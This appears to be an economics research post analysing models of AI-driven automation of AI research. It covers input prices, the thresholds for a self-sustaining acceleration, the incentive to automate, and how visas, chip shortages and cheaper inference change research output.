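*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli's October 2026 paper, models a lab with a fixed number of people and a fixed amount of compute. The lab's one economic choice is how to divide them among tasks to get as much research as possible. It can't buy more of either, so market prices don't affect that choice.

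Cunningham and colleagues include modelling the decision to automate and adding directed technical change in their list of future work. They want to know which research tasks labs choose to automate as AI improves, and how those choices affect the strength of the feedback.

### Months rather than years

Leaving prices out of a forecast does little harm if AI's abilities change much faster than prices do. Chan and colleagues note Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Neither researchers' pay nor chip rents moved nearly enough in those five months to explain the increase.

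We can also estimate how far a price change would move the date at which a lab hands over a task. Suppose an agent can already do the task, but costs twice as much as a researcher. The lab waits until the agent's cost has halved. If the cost falls by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

ln(2) / ln(g)

If the agent's price falls 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman measured, the lab waits about three months for the agent to break even. If it falls 3.2-fold a year, an estimate that counts only better software, the lab waits about seven months. Doubling researchers' pay would make the agent break even at once, three to seven months sooner. The 38% rise in H100 rents over the winter of 2025–26 would have delayed the break-even date by between six weeks and a little over three months.

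Higher pay also makes checking more expensive, which shortens the gain. For a task that AI can't do at any price, the gain is zero. But these gains of months apply only to adopting an agent that already exists. If researchers' high pay leads a lab to start building such an agent two years earlier, the effect on the date could be much larger, and nobody has estimated it.

### Fifteen per cent per point

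Automating sooner doesn't guarantee that the acceleration will sustain itself. To find out what would, Cunningham and colleagues follow a small gain in capability around the feedback loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On this scale Claude Opus 4.8 is one point ahead of Opus 4.7. With training compute and human labour fixed, progress keeps accelerating if

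(return to research) × (rise in research effort per point) × (points gained from more efficient algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be tripling each year, so the return is 1. They use 6.5 for the last factor, so making algorithms 1% more efficient adds 0.065 points of capability. For one point of capability to bring another, it therefore has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, which makes algorithms about 15% more efficient.

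Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point. At that rate, each point yields only about 0.6 of the next one, so progress slows unless the lab adds people or chips.

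Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes people's productivity, but research depends on experiments too. In Greenblatt's formula for software progress, research labour has an exponent of 0.55, so making people four times as productive makes research only 2.1 times as fast, or about 5% faster per point. The 1.4- to 2-fold gains in METR's survey amount to 2% to 4% per point even before that adjustment.

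However, an average can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each point would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and estimates of that rate vary a lot. The table varies only that rate and keeps the growth of research inputs at threefold a year.

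| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Rise in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 7% |

The tenfold estimate comes from Anson Ho of Epoch AI and covers all the software that goes into a model, not only the first stage of training. If both that estimate and the 9% figure are right, AI progress has already passed the threshold. I would not rely on either number, but it would be wrong to treat the gap between 9% and 15% as a safe margin.

 

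Input prices enter this calculation directly. Nobody can count research effort, so one way to measure its growth is to subtract the growth of input prices from the growth of research spending. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, no existing price index fits, because the price of compute falls quickly and researchers' pay doesn't. Suppose a lab triples its research spending in a year, spends 75% of it on compute, and pays its researchers the same as before. If compute gets 24% cheaper, research effort grows 3.7-fold and the threshold is 18%. If chip rents rise by 38% instead, research effort grows only 2.4-fold and the threshold is 12%. A forecaster who ignored prices would get a threshold of 15% in both cases.

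Prices also affect a second, slower loop, in which better AI earns a lab more money and the lab spends it on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a lab can do this without substantially changing the price of chips. That is reasonable for one lab, but the leading labs are all expanding at once. If 10% more revenue buys only 5% more chips because chip rents have gone up, this loop is half as strong as in their model.

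### How much would a lab have to spend on agents?

Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating the rise in research effort per point from a lab's accounts instead of a survey. If a lab minimizes its costs, each input's share of those costs equals its elasticity. For instance, if running agents takes 10% of the research budget, 10% more agents give 1% more research.

A better model makes each agent more useful, which resembles having more agents. The parameter γ measures by how much. Older research on the trade-off between training and running models implies a γ of 0.15 to 0.3, so one more point of capability is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more inference compute. The rise in research effort per point is then

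γ × (inference's share of research spending)

If γ is 0.3, the share has to be at least 51% to reach the threshold of 1/6.5. If γ is 0.15, it would have to be 103%, so the threshold can't be reached. Cunningham and colleagues don't report these percentages, which are calculated from their figures.

| Inference's share of research spending | Rise in effort per point, γ = 0.15 | Rise in effort per point, γ = 0.3 |
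|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 30% | 4.5% | 9% |
| 51% | 8% | 15% |
| 100% | 15% | 30% |

The calculation assumes that labs minimize their costs, that the return to research is 1, and that γ stays the same as AI improves. It also leaves out the feedback loop through revenue. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the estimate of γ combines results from two studies of different tasks and older models.

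If these assumptions hold, saving on pay can't bring a lab to the threshold by itself. The published accounts suggest that staff pay is at most about 40% of what labs spend on researchers and research compute together. A lab that dismissed all its researchers and spent their pay on agents would raise inference's share by at most 40 percentage points. With γ at 0.3, that adds 12% per point. To go further, the lab would have to run agents on chips it now uses for experiments and training.

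The two methods give very different estimates for the present, though. A rise of 9% per point requires inference to make up 30% to 60% of research spending. At OpenAI, coding agents used no more than 1% of research compute at the start of 2026, which implies a rise of at most 0.3% per point. Exaggeration in the survey could explain part of this thirtyfold gap, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

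The problem is more likely to be γ, which treats a better agent as a larger number of the old ones. In METR's speedrun study, agents had almost stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars, so another thousand copies would have added very little, while a model able to find the improvements they missed would have added a lot. Cunningham and colleagues take METR's result as a sign that feedback through extra inference is weak, which seems right. But the same result suggests that capability matters more, relative to quantity, than a γ of 0.3 implies. If so, labs might reach the threshold while spending far less than half of their research budgets on agents.

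### What a researcher is worth in agents

Tadepalli's model makes it possible to see how the incentive to automate changes as automation spreads. As before, α is the share of tasks AI can do, L the number of researchers, X the number of researchers the agents are equivalent to, and R research output. One more researcher is worth ((1 − α) · R / L)^(1/σ) and, by the same reasoning, one more AI researcher is worth (α · R / X)^(1/σ). Dividing the first by the second gives the researcher's worth in AI researchers:

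[(1 − α) · X / (α · L)]^(1/σ)

Tadepalli doesn't calculate this ratio, but it follows from the model's formula for research output. The table uses the paper's central σ of 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | 10 AI researchers per person | 20 AI researchers per person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44 | 136 |
| 80% | 4.5 | 14 |
| 91% | 1 | 3.1 |

When AI can do half the tasks, a lab has ten times as many agents per automatable task as people per human-only task. Research needs both kinds of task, so one more person adds as much as 44 more agents, and the lab would gain a great deal from an agent that could take over even a few of the human-only tasks. When AI can do 91% of the tasks, there are as many agents per automatable task as people per human-only task, and the lab gains nothing from making more tasks automatable until it has more agents.

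Wider automation weakens the incentive to automate further, while more efficient agents strengthen it. If the same chips can run twice as many agents, a researcher becomes worth about three times as many agents as before. These values depend heavily on σ. When AI can do half the tasks, raising σ to 0.83, the top of the paper's range, lowers a researcher's worth from 44 agents to 16.

These ratios are shadow prices, and market prices may differ. Suppose a researcher costs ten times as much as an agent that does the same work. At 50%, the lab would hire more people at that price if it could find them. At 80%, a researcher is worth only 4.5 agents, so the lab would rather cut staff and buy agents. It would save on pay by using the automation it already has, even though it has less reason to invent more automation.

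### Efficiency may matter more than automation

The model also predicts that, with people and physical compute fixed, AI progress will keep accelerating only if efficiency and capability both grow fast enough relative to research effort. Efficiency is the work an agent does per unit of compute, and capability is the share of tasks AI can do. If only efficiency grows, the tasks that still need humans hold up progress, while growth in capability alone means the lab spreads the same agents over more and more tasks.

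Tadepalli estimates efficiency growth mainly from the falling price of a given score on a benchmark of science questions, after removing the effect of better chips. For capability, the paper uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

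For both efficiency and capability, a value above 1 means growth is fast enough. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both values exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, only the capability value exceeded 1.

The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving, which accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, while σ accounts for only 2%. The acceleration never sustained itself in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it did in 85% of the fastest fifth. Estimates of efficiency growth range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. Tadepalli cautions that the 49% figure is not a probability, because the data are weak and the model leaves out experimental compute, which may be one of the biggest obstacles.

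A one-time rise in researchers' pay wouldn't change this forecast, even if it led labs to automate some tasks early, because the two conditions depend on how strongly efficiency and capability respond to research, not on their starting levels. Prices would matter if they changed what labs work on year after year. This is called directed technical change, and Cunningham and colleagues leave it for later work.

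Expensive researchers might then hinder recursive improvement rather than speed it up. They give labs a reason to work on capability, which reduces the need for people, but capability already grows fast enough in 85% of the draws. Efficiency is the slower of the two in 80% of the draws, and labs have more reason to work on it when chips are expensive. If labs concentrated so much on replacing researchers that efficiency grew 10% more slowly, the central estimate for efficiency would fall from 1.07 to 0.96. The acceleration would then eventually fade, even though AI would have taken over more tasks.

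Labs may not be able to choose between improving capability and cutting running costs. In the economic model, a single level of technology determines both. Many real improvements also affect both, since a better training method can produce an AI model that does more and costs less to run.

### More visas, fewer chips, cheaper agents

Changes in the supply of researchers or compute affect both the incentive to automate and the amount of research done, but not always in the same direction. The table uses Tadepalli's formula with σ = 0.61 and starts from a lab with 100 researchers and agents that do the work of 1,000 more. The second column measures the incentive as the number of agents one researcher is worth when AI can do half the tasks.

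| Change | Researcher's worth in agents | Research output, AI can do 50% of tasks | Research output, AI can do 80% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | – | – |
| 20% more researchers | 32 | +16% | +6% |
| Half as many agents | 14 | −14% | −40% |
| Twice as many agents | 136 | +11% | +56% |

Suppose first that a government grants more visas and the lab hires 20 more researchers. Each researcher is then worth less to the lab, and the competition that pushes up pay eases, so the incentive to automate weakens. But the lab also does more research, some of it on better agents, so automation could arrive sooner despite the weaker incentive. The new hires add less research the more tasks AI can already do. If they would otherwise have worked for another leading lab, the visas only move research from one lab to another.

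A chip shortage that halves the number of agents weakens the incentive to automate much more. It also reduces research by 14% if AI can do half the tasks and by 40% if it can do four-fifths. These figures are too small because experiments also need chips. By Greenblatt's formula, halving the chips for both agents and experiments would reduce progress by about a third in a lab where AI can do half the tasks.

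Over several years, however, a shortage might lead labs to develop algorithms that make better use of small training runs. Cunningham and colleagues note that academic labs already do this to some extent. A long shortage would slow research at first but might leave labs better able to improve AI without new chips.

The effect of much cheaper inference depends on why it got cheaper. If better software lets the lab run twice as many agents on the same chips, a researcher becomes worth 136 agents instead of 44, and the incentive to automate the remaining tasks rises steeply. But if AI can do half the tasks, research output rises by only 11%, because the half that only humans can do still limits it. With experiments unchanged, Greenblatt's exponents imply that overall progress would be only 6% faster. If chips get cheaper instead, and the lab doubles both its agents and its experiments, progress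 is about 45% faster.

A lab might also cut its prices for customers without any change in chips or software. Its own agents would need as much compute as before, but they would be slightly cheaper in that the lab would give up less customer revenue to run them.

Price cuts of this kind could mislead forecasters. Tadepalli's main measure of efficiency comes from market prices, and thinner profit margins lower prices without making models more efficient. In the central estimate, efficiency grows by 0.92 a year in logarithms and research inputs grow by 0.86. If as little as 0.07 of the 0.92 reflected thinner margins, efficiency would be growing too slowly to sustain an acceleration.
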